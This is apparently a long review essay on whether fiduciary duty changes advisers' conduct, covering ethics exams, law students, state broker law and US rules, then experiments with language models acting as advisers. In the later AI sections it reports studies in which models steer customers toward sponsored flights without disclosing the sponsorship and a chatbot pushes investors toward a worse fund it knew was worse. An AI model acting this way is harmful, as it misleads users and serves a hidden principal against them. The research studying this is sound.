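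The exam appears to have worked, which is surprising given that the Dutch bank's ethics program made no detectable difference to advice about loans. One likely reason is that advisers had to study to pass the exam, whereas a bank employee can sit through a course and forget it. Another possible reason is that the Dutch auditors recorded everyday bad advice, while the American records contain mostly rarer and more serious offenses. Training might deter an adviser from forging a signature without making them any more willing to talk a customer out of an unnecessary loan.

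### Leaving before the scandal

The exam also affected which advisers stayed at their firms when misconduct there suddenly increased. Those who had passed the older version were more likely to leave. After news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, the bank's advisers who had passed the older exam were the most likely to leave.

Walsh reports that advisers who took the older exam were 6.5 percent more likely to leave firms that later had a major scandal, and their departures in one year helped predict a scandal in the next. Some therefore seem to have left before there was any bad publicity to react to. They may have disliked what they saw, or wanted to protect their own reputations before the news came out.

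Training can therefore strengthen the selection shown in the earlier table. If the advisers who took ethics seriously leave a bad firm, those who remain will be worse on average, though none of them has changed. The advisers who left and their new clients benefit, but the old firm's clients lose the advisers who might have objected.

The exam's content also mattered less at firms where misconduct was common. An adviser whose colleagues sell the commission fund may stop believing what the exam taught, or the firm may have attracted people who never believed it. Either way, advisers seem to need some support at work to follow a fiduciary norm they learned for an exam.

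### Students of law and economics

Law school might be a better place to look for lasting change because students spend three years there, and lawyers owe fiduciary duties to their clients. Erlanger and Klegon (1978), in *Socialization Effects of Professional School*, surveyed students at the University of Wisconsin before they began law school in 1973 and again in the spring of their second year, and got complete answers from 136 of them. Several questions were about pro bono work, which lawyers do free or cheaply for people who can't afford the usual fee.

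| | Before law school | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that pro bono work is a professional obligation (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 3.95 |
| Agreement that lawyers should lead the way in social change (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 4.11 |
| Said that the chance to do pro bono work would definitely not matter in choosing a job | 28% | 56% |
| Wanted to spend at least 20 percent of their time on pro bono work | 36% | 22% |

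The students' beliefs about what lawyers should do hardly changed, but their plans for their own careers changed substantially. They may have become less idealistic, or they may have learned how few firms would pay them for such work. Erlanger and Klegon suggest that researchers should pay as much attention to the job market as to education. Their study had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell whether other young Americans were losing interest in social reform in the same years.

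A later study, *Law Student Idealism and Job Choice*, found that more than half of its respondents had expressed some interest in public interest law before law school, but only 13 percent took a job in legal aid, a public defender's office or a nonprofit. Among those who had been interested in such jobs, the best predictors of taking one were political views and taking part in a social action program during law school. The program may have strengthened students' commitment, but those who joined were probably already the most committed.

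None of this is direct evidence about fiduciary loyalty, since a corporate lawyer who never does pro bono work can still be loyal to clients. In Wisconsin, law school may even have strengthened the idea of duty to a client. Students there rated how much various jobs used a lawyer's special skills. Their rating for investigating government agencies, as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader did, fell from 6.9 to 6.2 on a nine-point scale. In interviews, students said Nader didn't fit the school's image of a lawyer, partly because he "doesn't have a client". They seem to have learned that a lawyer serves a particular person, which is close to what fiduciary law requires.

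Landsman and McNeel (2004), in *Moral Judgment of Law Students Across Three Years*, concluded that law school had no significant effect on the students' moral judgment. They used a test that presents dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal food from a hoarder to save his starving family, and has test takers rate and rank possible reasons for acting. Test takers score higher if they favor general principles, such as the value of human life, over reasons such as avoiding punishment, pleasing others or obeying the law.

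In earlier research, auditors who scored higher on the test were less likely to give in to a client, so the scores are somewhat related to conduct. But the test is an awkward measure of fiduciary loyalty. A trustee has to put one person's interests first, even if a stranger needs the money more, and a test that rewards impartial principles may not measure whether someone has learned to do that.

Other research found that students' values did change. Landsman and McNeel describe a study by Lawrence Krieger and Kennon Sheldon at two law schools, where students moved away from valuing community service and toward valuing appearance and image. Both findings could be right, since people can reason about a dilemma as well as before but care less about acting on the answer. More recently, pilot studies described in Utrecht University's *The Development of Moral and Ethical Reasoning in the Law Curriculum*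 found no sign of cynical or amoral reasoning among the university's law students, but the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

People often suspect that economics teaches selfishness, and the Frankfurt students were studying economics or business, so other research on economics students is a useful comparison. Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier examined real donations at the University of Zurich, where students could choose each semester to pay a small sum into two social funds. In a 2003 article, they reported that economics students were less generous because of who chose the subject, not because of what they learned. This agrees with the Frankfurt results, where the gap was already present among students who had barely begun their courses.

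### Separating the duty from the rest of the training

The exam study comes closest to testing a fiduciary norm, because its ethics questions dealt with fiduciary duty. Every adviser in the comparison owed that duty, and colleagues at the same firm faced the same regulators, but their conduct varied with how much of their exam had covered rules and ethics. This supports the view that fiduciary law works partly because people learn from it what their role requires. It also suggests that imposing the duty isn't enough if advisers spend little time learning about it.

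But the older exam also had more questions about records, pay and clients' money, and perhaps those mattered most. Studying the rules against fraud might improve a salesperson's behavior just as much, even if the salesperson owes clients no fiduciary duty.

Regulators could find out by randomly assigning candidates to one of two versions of the exam. One would have extra questions about putting the client's interests first, and the other about record-keeping and fraud. Both would be the same length, with pass marks set so that the same share of candidates passed. After several years, researchers could compare the funds that the two groups recommended to similar clients. They should look especially at clients who never ask about charges, since an adviser who cares only about reputation has little reason to give those clients the cheap fund.

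## American brokers with and without an enforceable fiduciary duty

The exam study couldn't compare clients who can sue over a fiduciary duty with clients who can't, because every adviser in it owed that duty. Sales of annuities, a common retirement investment, allow that comparison. Two American brokers who sell the same annuities a few miles apart, on opposite sides of a state line, may owe their clients different duties. If fiduciary duty works through the threat of a lawsuit, clients should get better products in the state where they can sue.

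### Why the law changes at the state line

The United States licenses investment advisers and brokers separately. A 1940 federal law makes investment advisers fiduciaries but leaves out brokers, because lawmakers saw brokers as merely carrying out customers' orders. Many brokers now give much the same advice as investment advisers, and those who hold both licenses are fiduciaries nationwide. Until 2020, people with only a broker's license had to recommend products that were "suitable" for the client, but they could choose the suitable product that paid them most.

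Courts in some states have imposed a stricter duty. *From Conflict to Trust* (Yuan, 2025) lists four states where brokers are clearly fiduciaries (California, Missouri, South Carolina and South Dakota) and fourteen where courts have said they are not, including Arizona, Oregon and New York. The other 32 are somewhere in between. In Louisiana, for example, whether a broker is a fiduciary depends partly on how much the client understands about investing.

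Suppose the adviser choosing between two funds is a broker, and both funds are suitable. A client who ends up $100 worse off has little ground for complaint in Arizona, but in California can argue that the broker put an $80 commission ahead of the client's interests. California's fiduciary duty raises the expected penalty, p × D. It might also raise m, the weight of conscience, if brokers accept the duty as a moral obligation.

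Clients can hardly be responding to the duty when they choose an adviser, because surveys for the SEC found that people often couldn't tell which kind of adviser they had, and many assumed that all advisers were fiduciaries. State law is therefore unlikely to work by giving both sides the same expectations. Clients can still benefit from a duty they have never heard of, because they may learn about it when they complain. Most disputes with brokers go to arbitration run by FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator. In 2024, customers alleged a breach of fiduciary duty in 1,252 of these cases, more than any other claim.

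### A quarter of a percentage point

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025), the annuity study that DeMott cites, used these differences in state law to measure how the duty affects clients. It examined deferred annuities, in which a client's savings grow for some years before the client can convert them into a regular income. In a fixed indexed annuity, growth may follow a stock index, with a cap on gains and protection against losses. In a variable annuity, the client chooses among investment funds, and the fees and options are harder to understand.

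The researchers had records of 22,472 contracts that one large financial company sold between 2013 and 2015 in counties along the borders where brokers' duties changed. Neighboring counties can differ for reasons unrelated to the duty, so the researchers used advisers with both licenses as a comparison group. Those advisers were fiduciaries on both sides of the border, so any difference between what they sold on one side and the other must have had another cause.

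Annuities sold by brokers had risk-adjusted annual returns 0.20 percentage points higher where brokers owed a fiduciary duty. Returns on annuities sold by advisers with both licenses were 0.06 points lower there, which could easily be chance. The gap between these two differences is about 0.25 points, a fair amount compared with the average return of 2.8 percent. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.47 points.

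The average contract sold by a broker was worth $119,400, so 25 basis points comes to about $300 in the first year. Over 20 years, that contract would grow to about $207,400 at 2.80 percent a year and about $217,700 at 3.05 percent, a difference of roughly $10,300 for the client.

Brokers with a fiduciary duty got these results by choosing different products from the same range. They sold more fixed indexed annuities and fewer variable ones, and the variable annuities they did sell offered more funds with better ratings. The estimate of the duty's benefit assumes that clients make the best use of their contracts, which many won't. But the estimate hardly changed when Bhattacharya and colleagues assumed that 1 percent of clients a year would give up their annuity early and pay a charge.

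Being a fiduciary did not guarantee good advice. In states where brokers owed no fiduciary duty, the annuities they sold had risk-adjusted returns 0.19 points higher than those sold by advisers with both licenses, who did owe one. The two groups worked for different firms and served different clients, so the gap doesn't mean that the duty made anyone worse, but it does suggest that comparing fiduciaries with everyone else is a poor way to measure the duty's effect.

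### Firms that leave and firms that improve

Counties where brokers owed a fiduciary duty had about 16 percent fewer brokerage firms. The average border county had about three firms, so the difference was about one firm for every two counties. Small local firms were affected most.

Opponents of fiduciary rules have long argued that the duty makes firms pay for lawyers, record-keeping and insurance whether their advice is good or bad. These fixed costs could raise average returns without improving anyone's advice. Suppose three firms sell annuities returning 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 percent, and earn $50,000, $90,000 and $80,000 before fixed costs. If fixed costs rise from $40,000 to $60,000, the first firm closes and the average return rises from 2.5 to 2.75 percent, even though the other two sell the same annuities as before. If the firm with the best annuities had been the one earning $50,000,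 the average would have fallen.

In either case, no one starts selling an annuity that returns more than 3.0 percent. The firms that stay open gain some clients, but this can't attract a better firm that was previously unprofitable, because that firm would have earned even less than the one that has just closed.

In Bhattacharya and colleagues' model, a firm's profit is what it earns from its clients minus its fixed costs. The duty may raise the fixed costs, or it may add a cost that grows as the advice gets worse. Only the added cost gives firms a reason to sell better products, so only that can make unusually good advice more common. The researchers therefore looked at sales with returns far above what was normal for the same border, month and client age.

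| Return above normal by at least | Brokers without the duty | Brokers with the duty | Both licenses, same states as brokers without the duty | Both licenses, same states as brokers with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| 2 points | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 3 points | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Brokers still rarely sold very good products, but such sales were more than twice as common where brokers owed the duty. Higher fixed costs can't explain that difference. A second test gave less clear results. If the duty makes bad advice costly, a firm with offices both where the duty applies and where it doesn't should sell better products where it applies. The products such firms sold under the duty had no higher risk-adjusted returns, though they were better on most of the other characteristics measured.

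They then estimated the whole model and used it to simulate the market without the rise in fixed costs. About 98 percent of the improvement in advice remained, and almost all of the lost firms came back. In other simulations, a stricter duty improved advice further but also drove out more firms.

### What makes bad advice costly

These results show that the duty changed what brokers sold, but they do not show why bad advice became less attractive. The extra cost in the model could reflect fear of liability (p × D), conscience (m) or changes in how firms pay and train their brokers.

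Liability is a more natural explanation than conscience, mainly because the duty was so obscure. Researchers had to read court decisions to work out which states imposed it. A firm's lawyers have good reason to read those decisions too, but an individual broker may never have heard of them, and a duty can't change how brokers see their role if they don't know they have it. Some brokers evidently did know, since advisers reported feeling constrained by the duty in the earlier legal research that Yuan and Bhattacharya et al. both rely on.

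The duty's effect also seems to depend on the broker's employer. Bhattacharya and colleagues measured how far brokers' sales fell short of the best annuities. The duty narrowed that shortfall by 12 percent among brokers at brokerage firms, but by only 6 percent among brokers at firms registered as both brokers and advisers. Perhaps the second kind of firm already had systems for supervising fiduciaries and applied some of them to everyone.

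### The Labor Department's rule

In 2016 the US Department of Labor, which oversees workplace pensions, tried to make most brokers who advised on retirement savings fiduciaries. Its 1975 test for fiduciary status covered only people who gave advice regularly. Someone who retires and moves a lifetime's savings out of an employer's plan may need advice only once, so the broker who gives it could easily fall outside the test. Under the new rule, brokers could still earn commissions if they acknowledged their fiduciary duty, disclosed their conflicts of interest and met other conditions.

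Insurers generally paid brokers more for selling expensive variable annuities. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, found that sales of variable annuities were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. After the Department of Labor proposed its fiduciary rule, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52 percent.

The rule never took full effect, so brokers and firms must have been responding largely to what they expected. Firms had good reason to prepare for the lawsuits the rule would allow, so their response doesn't show that announcing a duty is enough. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which Yuan cites, 86 percent of participating firms said they had reduced the number or types of mutual funds available to retirement investors, and 48 percent had cut back their annuities. Brokers at these firms could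 no longer sell the withdrawn products, regardless of how they felt about their clients.

Yuan studied broker misconduct rather than sales, using records from FINRA's public database on matters such as settled customer disputes, regulatory penalties and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing. In fourteen states, brokers had owed no fiduciary duty, so those states had the most to gain from the rule. Yuan compared border counties in those states with neighboring counties where brokers already owed some version of the duty.

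Misconduct fell in both groups after 2016, but further in the newly covered counties. The share of brokers with a recorded offense in a given year fell by about 20 percent more there, and the number of offenses per broker by about 40 percent more. Yuan estimates that this saved clients about $300,000 per county per year, assuming 250 brokers in a county and a loss of $400,000 per offense. Customer disputes accounted for much of the difference. Publicity about the rule probably made clients more likely to complain, so the true improvement may have been larger.

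Yuan interprets the results as evidence of deterrence. Misconduct fell more in counties with a more trusting population, where clients may check less carefully, and in counties where brokers were less likely to lose their jobs after misconduct. Legal liability seems to have mattered most where little else kept brokers honest. However, those counties may also have had more misconduct to begin with, in which case anything that improved brokers' behavior would have had a larger effect there.

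Selection may have contributed as well, since fewer new brokers started work in the newly covered counties, relative to the others.

### What happened after the court annulled it

A federal appeals court struck down the rule in March 2018. In Yuan's data, brokers' conduct in the newly covered counties began to improve noticeably that year. If the threat of liability under the rule had been all that restrained them, their conduct should have worsened again. The number of offenses did rebound slightly in 2020.

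This delay weakens the annulment as a test. Clients often take a long time to discover bad advice and complain about it, so many of the offenses recorded in 2018 would have happened before the rule was annulled. Fewer complaints that year may mean only that brokers had behaved better in 2016 and 2017.

Firms also had reason to expect another rule, because the SEC was working on one and several states were considering their own. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest, adopted in June 2019, required brokers to act in their customers' best interest but did not make them fiduciaries. Yuan compared the three years before and after 2019 and found that misconduct rose in the newly covered counties relative to the others. Yuan suggests that firms had expected a stricter rule and relaxed when it didn't come. That would fit the deterrence explanation well, but the evidence is thin, because the increase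 was only marginally significant, and only in some versions of the analysis. The regulation also took effect in mid-2020, during the pandemic, so brokers had other reasons to behave differently that year.

Some changes would have lasted even if every broker had stopped worrying about new rules. Brokers in the newly covered counties became 1.7 percentage points more likely, relative to brokers elsewhere, to get an investment adviser's license. That license carries a fiduciary duty, which the court's decision did not remove. Firms that had retrained their staff or dropped expensive products may also have seen no reason to change back, particularly if they might soon have to make the same changes again.

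Good conduct that continued after the annulment is therefore little evidence of whether brokers had internalized loyalty. A better test would be to follow brokers who never took the second license and whose firms brought back the old commissions and products. If these brokers still steered clients away from expensive annuities, a changed sense of their role would be a plausible explanation. Yuan's data are county averages, so they can't be used to separate these brokers from the rest.

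### The law in 2026

The Labor Department tried again in 2024 with a rule that would have covered one-time advice about moving money out of a workplace plan. Two federal courts in Texas suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down on 12 and 17 March 2026, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test* (2026). On 18 March the US Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule from its regulations, restored the 1975 test and said it had no current plans to write another rule. Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) reports that in April the department also agreed to revive a 2005 opinion that such one-time advice doesn't usually make someone a fiduciary.

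Brokers must follow the SEC's best-interest standard, but it doesn't apply to insurance products that aren't registered as securities, such as some annuities. Investment advisers remain fiduciaries under federal law, but the duties of people with only a broker's license still depend partly on the state.

Daniel Aronowitz, who heads the department's benefits agency, said the 2024 rule had wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents "when there was not a relationship of trust and confidence". Many clients would expect to have such a relationship with the person advising them on their life savings. Tim Hauser, a former senior official at the same agency, told Bloomberg Government that insurance agents shouldn't be able to present themselves as investment professionals without accepting the legal obligations.

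The 2026 decisions may offer a better test than the 2018 annulment of whether the prospect of regulation restrains brokers, because firms now have much less reason to prepare for a new federal rule. If sales of expensive annuities rise in states where brokers owe no fiduciary duty, but not in neighboring states where they do, that would suggest it did. Firms may still be cautious, since industry groups accept that a future administration could start the process again.

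## Language models in trust games and professional roles

Researchers who study brokers can't easily separate the effect of a fiduciary's title from the effects of the lawsuits, supervision and training that come with it. With language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, they can change the title alone. A company that deploys a model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. A researcher can ask the same model the same question many times, with and without "you are a fiduciary" in that prompt.

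Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that human agents who misbehave, unlike software, can face financial and even criminal penalties. In the condition for a profitable breach, G > p × D + m, the expected penalty p × D is therefore zero for the model itself, though someone may sue the company that runs it. But models learn from text that people wrote, including a lot about lawsuits and ruined careers, so a model may imitate the caution of a professional who fears being sued.

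### Predicting what receivers will return

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) studied 20 models. They asked each model to imagine being a behavioral economist, described what five receivers in a trust game had returned, and asked what share the next receiver would return.

A single answer would depend heavily on the five examples. To remove their influence, Yan and colleagues used each answer to generate the next set of examples. The five senders always passed $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, which tripled to $75 for the receivers. If a model predicted 60 percent, a program gave each of those dollars a 60 percent chance of going back to the sender, and the five resulting pairs became the model's next examples.

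Suppose a model would predict 37 percent if it had no examples, and that it gives equal weight to this expectation and to the examples. If the examples start at 90 percent, its average predictions will be:

63.5%, 50.3%, 43.6%, 40.3%, 38.7% ...

If the predictions start at 10 percent, they rise toward 37 percent. Yan and colleagues ran 270 of these chains for each model, from nine starting points, and the predictions usually settled within 20 rounds.

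GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the pattern of human returns, which average 37.2 percent. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns than people make. The predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two values, as if there were two kinds of receiver.

These are predictions about other players, so they don't show how trustworthy a model is. A model that predicts low returns may still serve its users well, just as a cynical accountant may be honest. In a smaller test, the models played the receiver themselves after seeing one earlier pair. Yan and colleagues then used GPT-4.1's predictions about people to forecast its own choices. The typical error was 11.9 percentage points, compared with 12.7 for a forecast based on human data and 16.1 for one that treated every share as equally likely. GPT-4.1's predictions therefore helped forecast its own play, but hardly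 more than the human data did.

GPT-4.1 also predicted higher returns for kinder and more competent senders. It predicted about 18 percent for a sender who was neither kind nor competent, 20 percent for one who was only competent, 35 percent for one who was only kind and 45 percent for one who was both. A fiduciary owes clients the same loyalty however kind or competent they are, so a model that treated its users this way would make a poor fiduciary.

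### Playing a character

A model can describe a role correctly and still not act it out. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three models how traits such as age, education and openness affect trust. The models then played the sender in a trust game as 50 invented people with different combinations of those traits.

When the researchers asked for predictions in dollars, Gemma 2 27B usually ranked the groups in nearly the same order as the amounts it later sent them. The typical correlation between the two rankings was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Some of these mismatches mean little, because a trait such as age had almost no effect on the amounts, which left the order of the groups close to random. But the models were also badly wrong about how much some traits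 mattered. In all three, the predicted share of the variation in giving explained by openness differed from the actual share by about 55 percentage points.

Mannekote and colleagues also gave the models a different theory of who would be generous, which tended to make their play less consistent with that theory. These results concern only senders, so they are evidence about trust, not trustworthiness. They still suggest that a model's good answer to "What does a fiduciary owe a client?" is weak evidence of what the model will recommend.

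Giving language models characters to play has had only a modest effect on cooperation. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, wrote 20 characters, including a nurse who puts her family's safety first and a car salesman who is used to earning more from a deal than his customer. Four small models each took on every character and played against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no character. In each of 15 rounds, the two players chatted and then chose to split or steal. The payoffs were the same as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but in points.

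Both players split in about 74 percent of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11 percent. Selfish characters stole more often than kind or dutiful ones, but the model also mattered a great deal. Two of the four models split in every round of most games, whichever character they played. The two characters the researchers classed as analytical exploited their opponents the most, but two are too few to generalize from.

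The prompts also described much of the behavior being tested. In one, for example, the character refuses to take advantage of anyone, even if he loses out. A model that splits the money in that role is following the description. Giving the model the word "fiduciary" is a harder test because it has to infer what the role requires.

### When the professional rule changes

Professional duties differ in ways that a general instruction to be good doesn't capture. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information in rare cases if hearing it would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer must not knowingly mislead a court, even to help a client. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether models change their behavior when the professional rule changes and keep it the same when only irrelevant details change.

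Researchers drew rules on honesty, confidentiality and autonomy from 24 professional and regulatory documents in medicine, law, finance and national security. They wrote 107 scenarios based on these rules and gave each one to 12 language models ten times. Three language models graded the answers. On average, 95.9 percent of the recommended actions matched the professional rule, and scores in finance ranged from 96.7 to 99.4 percent.

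The models were much less likely to give the profession's own reason. They gave it in anywhere from 25.6 percent of answers (Gemma 2 27B) to 76.9 percent (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite). In most of the rest, they appealed to a general principle such as honesty. The exact shares depend on the grader, since one grader found the right professional reason in 29 percent of all answers and the other two found it in about half.

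In a separate set of 144 scenarios, the researchers changed details that should have made no difference:

| Detail changed | Answers that matched the professional rule |
|---|---|
| Profession named or only implied | 89.1% and 88.1% |
| Model decides or only advises | 89.0% and 88.1% |
| High or low stakes | 93.7% and 83.4% |

The models apparently recognized a doctor's or an adviser's situation without the job title. If they also recognize a fiduciary's situation, adding the word "fiduciary" to a prompt that already describes a trusting client may change very little.

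It is more worrying that the models' compliance with professional rules varied with the stakes. Doctors must be candid with patients about small matters as well as large ones. Llama 3.1 70B followed that rule in every high-stakes case but in only 8.8 percent of the matching low-stakes cases. Such a model might fail to mention a small matter like an $80 commission. By contrast, most models were more likely to break medical confidentiality when the stakes were high, even though the stakes were not high enough to justify it under the professional rule.

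No doctor, lawyer or financial professional checked Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's answer key. The scenarios also test whether a model knows the right action more than whether it resists temptation, because nobody instructed the models to earn money at the client's expense.

### A sponsor in the system prompt

Companies can easily give such instructions. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping assistant that finds an item for $425 but buys it for $450 because the company running the assistant has a deal with the seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank instructions from the company or developer above the user's, so a model may be serving a second principal the user doesn't know about.

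Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to favor airlines that paid the site a commission. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Models also recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64 percent) than to those who seemed poor (49 percent). The gap may reflect some concern for people who can't afford the extra cost, but a fiduciary owes rich clients loyalty too.

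A loyal adviser shouldn't change a recommendation because it pays a higher commission. When Wu and colleagues varied the commission on sponsored flights from 1 to 20 percent, the models didn't consistently recommend those flights more often at higher commissions. This doesn't necessarily show loyalty, because many models recommended them so often that the rate could hardly have risen.

In another test, customers asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But about 65 percent of the time, models that mentioned the alternative didn't say it was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus, which was among the least likely to recommend a sponsored flight, almost never disclosed the sponsorship. By the standards of fiduciary law this is a serious omission,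 because a client can't consent to a conflict of interest without knowing about it.

Wu and colleagues then came close to testing a duty of loyalty by instructing the same models to serve only the customer, serve only the company, or weigh the interests of both equally. Most models shifted as instructed, though many still recommended some sponsored flights when told to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended them more often than before, whatever the instruction, and often did so more than 90 percent of the time when told to serve only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, when it answered without extended reasoning, recommended far fewer sponsored flights even when told to serve only the company. Because the models differed so much, results from one of them would not show how instructions to be loyal affect the others.

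Customers can protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated sponsored-recommendation experiments on twelve models and found that a user's request for a comparison table, about thirty words or word fragments long, removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, except when the sponsored products were harmful. The Dutch bank customers who asked about the oath also changed the advice they got with a single remark, possibly because of the adviser's conscience. A comparison table works by putting the two prices side by side.

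These experiments show what models do when a company asks them to favor a sponsor, not what any particular chatbot does today. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft say that advertising should be separate from their chatbots' ordinary answers and should not influence those answers.

### What a disloyal chatbot costs its clients

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) measured how far people follow a chatbot working for someone else. Investors in the online experiment decided how much of a regular income of 100 units to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, and the other charged 6 units and 3 percent.

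An investor who put in 50 units each time would keep (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 units with the first provider and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with the second, before any growth. The first provider is therefore better for this investor however the index performs. The second is better for someone who puts in 100 units, who would keep 91.2 units with it and 89.2 with the first.

Among investors who received no advice, 64 percent chose the better of two providers. Other investors first talked to an adviser whose task was to promote one of the two, picked at random. Some advisers were chatbots based on GPT-5 mini, and others were people with no financial training who earned a £2.50 commission if they succeeded.

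| Adviser | Investors who chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Investors who chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90% | 35% |
| Person on commission | 80% | 49% |

When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right 99 percent of the time, so the chatbot's bad advice did not come from ignorance. In fiduciary terms, it was competent enough to meet the duty of care, but the instruction made it disloyal.

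Disclosure didn't help either. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on their choice, but not which choice would earn it or how large it was. An adviser might give a similarly general notice instead of stating the commission in dollars, so a more specific disclosure might have worked better. The prompt left the chatbot no choice about whom to serve, so Greubel and colleagues were studying only the investors' choices.

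### Testing the word "fiduciary"

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) made models fiduciaries in *Same Person, Different Advice*, although they were studying something else. They asked seven models what share of their savings real American households should hold in stocks. The prompts used two answers that the same person had given, two years apart, to a question about financial risk. For 100 households, changing only that answer moved the recommended share by 12 to 18 percentage points on average. Adding a system prompt that made the model a fiduciary and told it to act in the client's best interest changed that figure by less than two points in every model.

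The fiduciary role therefore didn't make the advice noticeably steadier. But the models had no commission to earn or sponsor to please, so we can't tell from Bakshi and colleagues' study whether the role makes a model more loyal.

An instruction to serve someone's best interests also leaves the model to decide what those interests are. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, 2026) reports a related problem when models represented voters' long-term interests instead of copying their opinions. The models' positions were closer to expert consensus where one existed, but on disputed questions they leaned toward the models' default views.

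A proper test would ask a language model to advise a client choosing between a cheap fund and a commission fund. The model would act as a fiduciary, a salesperson or a neutral assistant, and every prompt would state that the commission fund costs the client $100 more and earns the firm $80 more. Each role would have two prompts, making six in total. One would add that clients can sue over bad advice, and the other would add an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about office hours.

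| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The fiduciary recommends the cheap fund more often than the assistant, with or without the mention of lawsuits | The model associates the word with putting clients first |
| The fiduciary does so only when the prompt mentions lawsuits | The word matters mainly together with legal risk |
| Mentioning lawsuits has the same effect in every role, and the roles don't differ | The model responds to the penalty and not to the role |
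| The fiduciary and the assistant give the same advice, and the salesperson recommends the cheap fund less often | The title "salesperson" makes advice worse, and "fiduciary" adds nothing |

The prompts shouldn't say whose interests come first, because the experiment would test obedience, as Wu and colleagues' did. A separate version should say whose interests come first without using the word "fiduciary". If it works equally well, the word is only shorthand for that instruction. Another version should use a respectable title that carries no duty of loyalty, such as "senior adviser", to check whether any respectable title improves the advice.

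Researchers would also need to check whether the roles affect competence. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found that giving models a persona, including a profession, could make them worse at practical tasks. Some trials should have no commission, so that any difference between the roles must come from skill. Researchers should record which fund the model recommends, whether it discloses the commission, and whether it states the amount.

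Asking the same question a thousand times is not much better than asking it ten times, because an oddity in the wording affects every answer. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in recommendations of the cheap fund, researchers would need about 400 independent answers for each version, preferably from many different clients, funds and phrasings. They should also test several models, because GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Opus responded so differently to the same instructions. Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (2026), which *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites, is about sponsorship bias caused by a model's role, so it may already include some of this work.

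Finally, the researchers should raise the commission in steps, from $8 to $80 to $800 and beyond, while keeping the client's loss at $100. When lawsuits aren't mentioned, the commission at which a model starts recommending the worse fund half the time is its closest equivalent to m. If that commission were $50 for the neutral assistant and $500 for the fiduciary, the word "fiduciary" would be making the model much more loyal. If it were $50 for both, a company that called its chatbot a fiduciary would give clients a reason to trust it without making it any more loyal.

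## Training language models on fiduciary norms

A system prompt can instruct a model to act as a fiduciary, but the instruction lasts only until someone rewrites the prompt. Training changes the model itself, so a norm learned in training might still shape its advice when the prompt doesn't mention duty, or even includes an instruction to sell. Researchers have proposed training models on fiduciary norms since at least 2023, but most of the evidence so far comes from training on other norms.

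### Nay's test of fiduciary knowledge

*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) describes a client who hires an AI system to manage her retirement savings. The system takes enormous risks when she tells it to maximize her expected wealth. When she tells it to maximize her chance of having at least enough to live comfortably, it makes her rich on paper by buying assets she can't sell without collapsing their price. Each correction fixes one failure, but nobody can list every failure in advance. Nay proposed adding "and serve as a fiduciary to me" to the instruction, so that the system could draw on the many court decisions about how fiduciaries should behave.

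The vagueness of fiduciary duty becomes an advantage in training language models. People find a general standard hard to apply because they can't be sure how a court will later rule. Nay argued that for AI systems most of the difficulty comes earlier, in training. A model that has learned the standard can then easily apply it to situations that no rule mentions.

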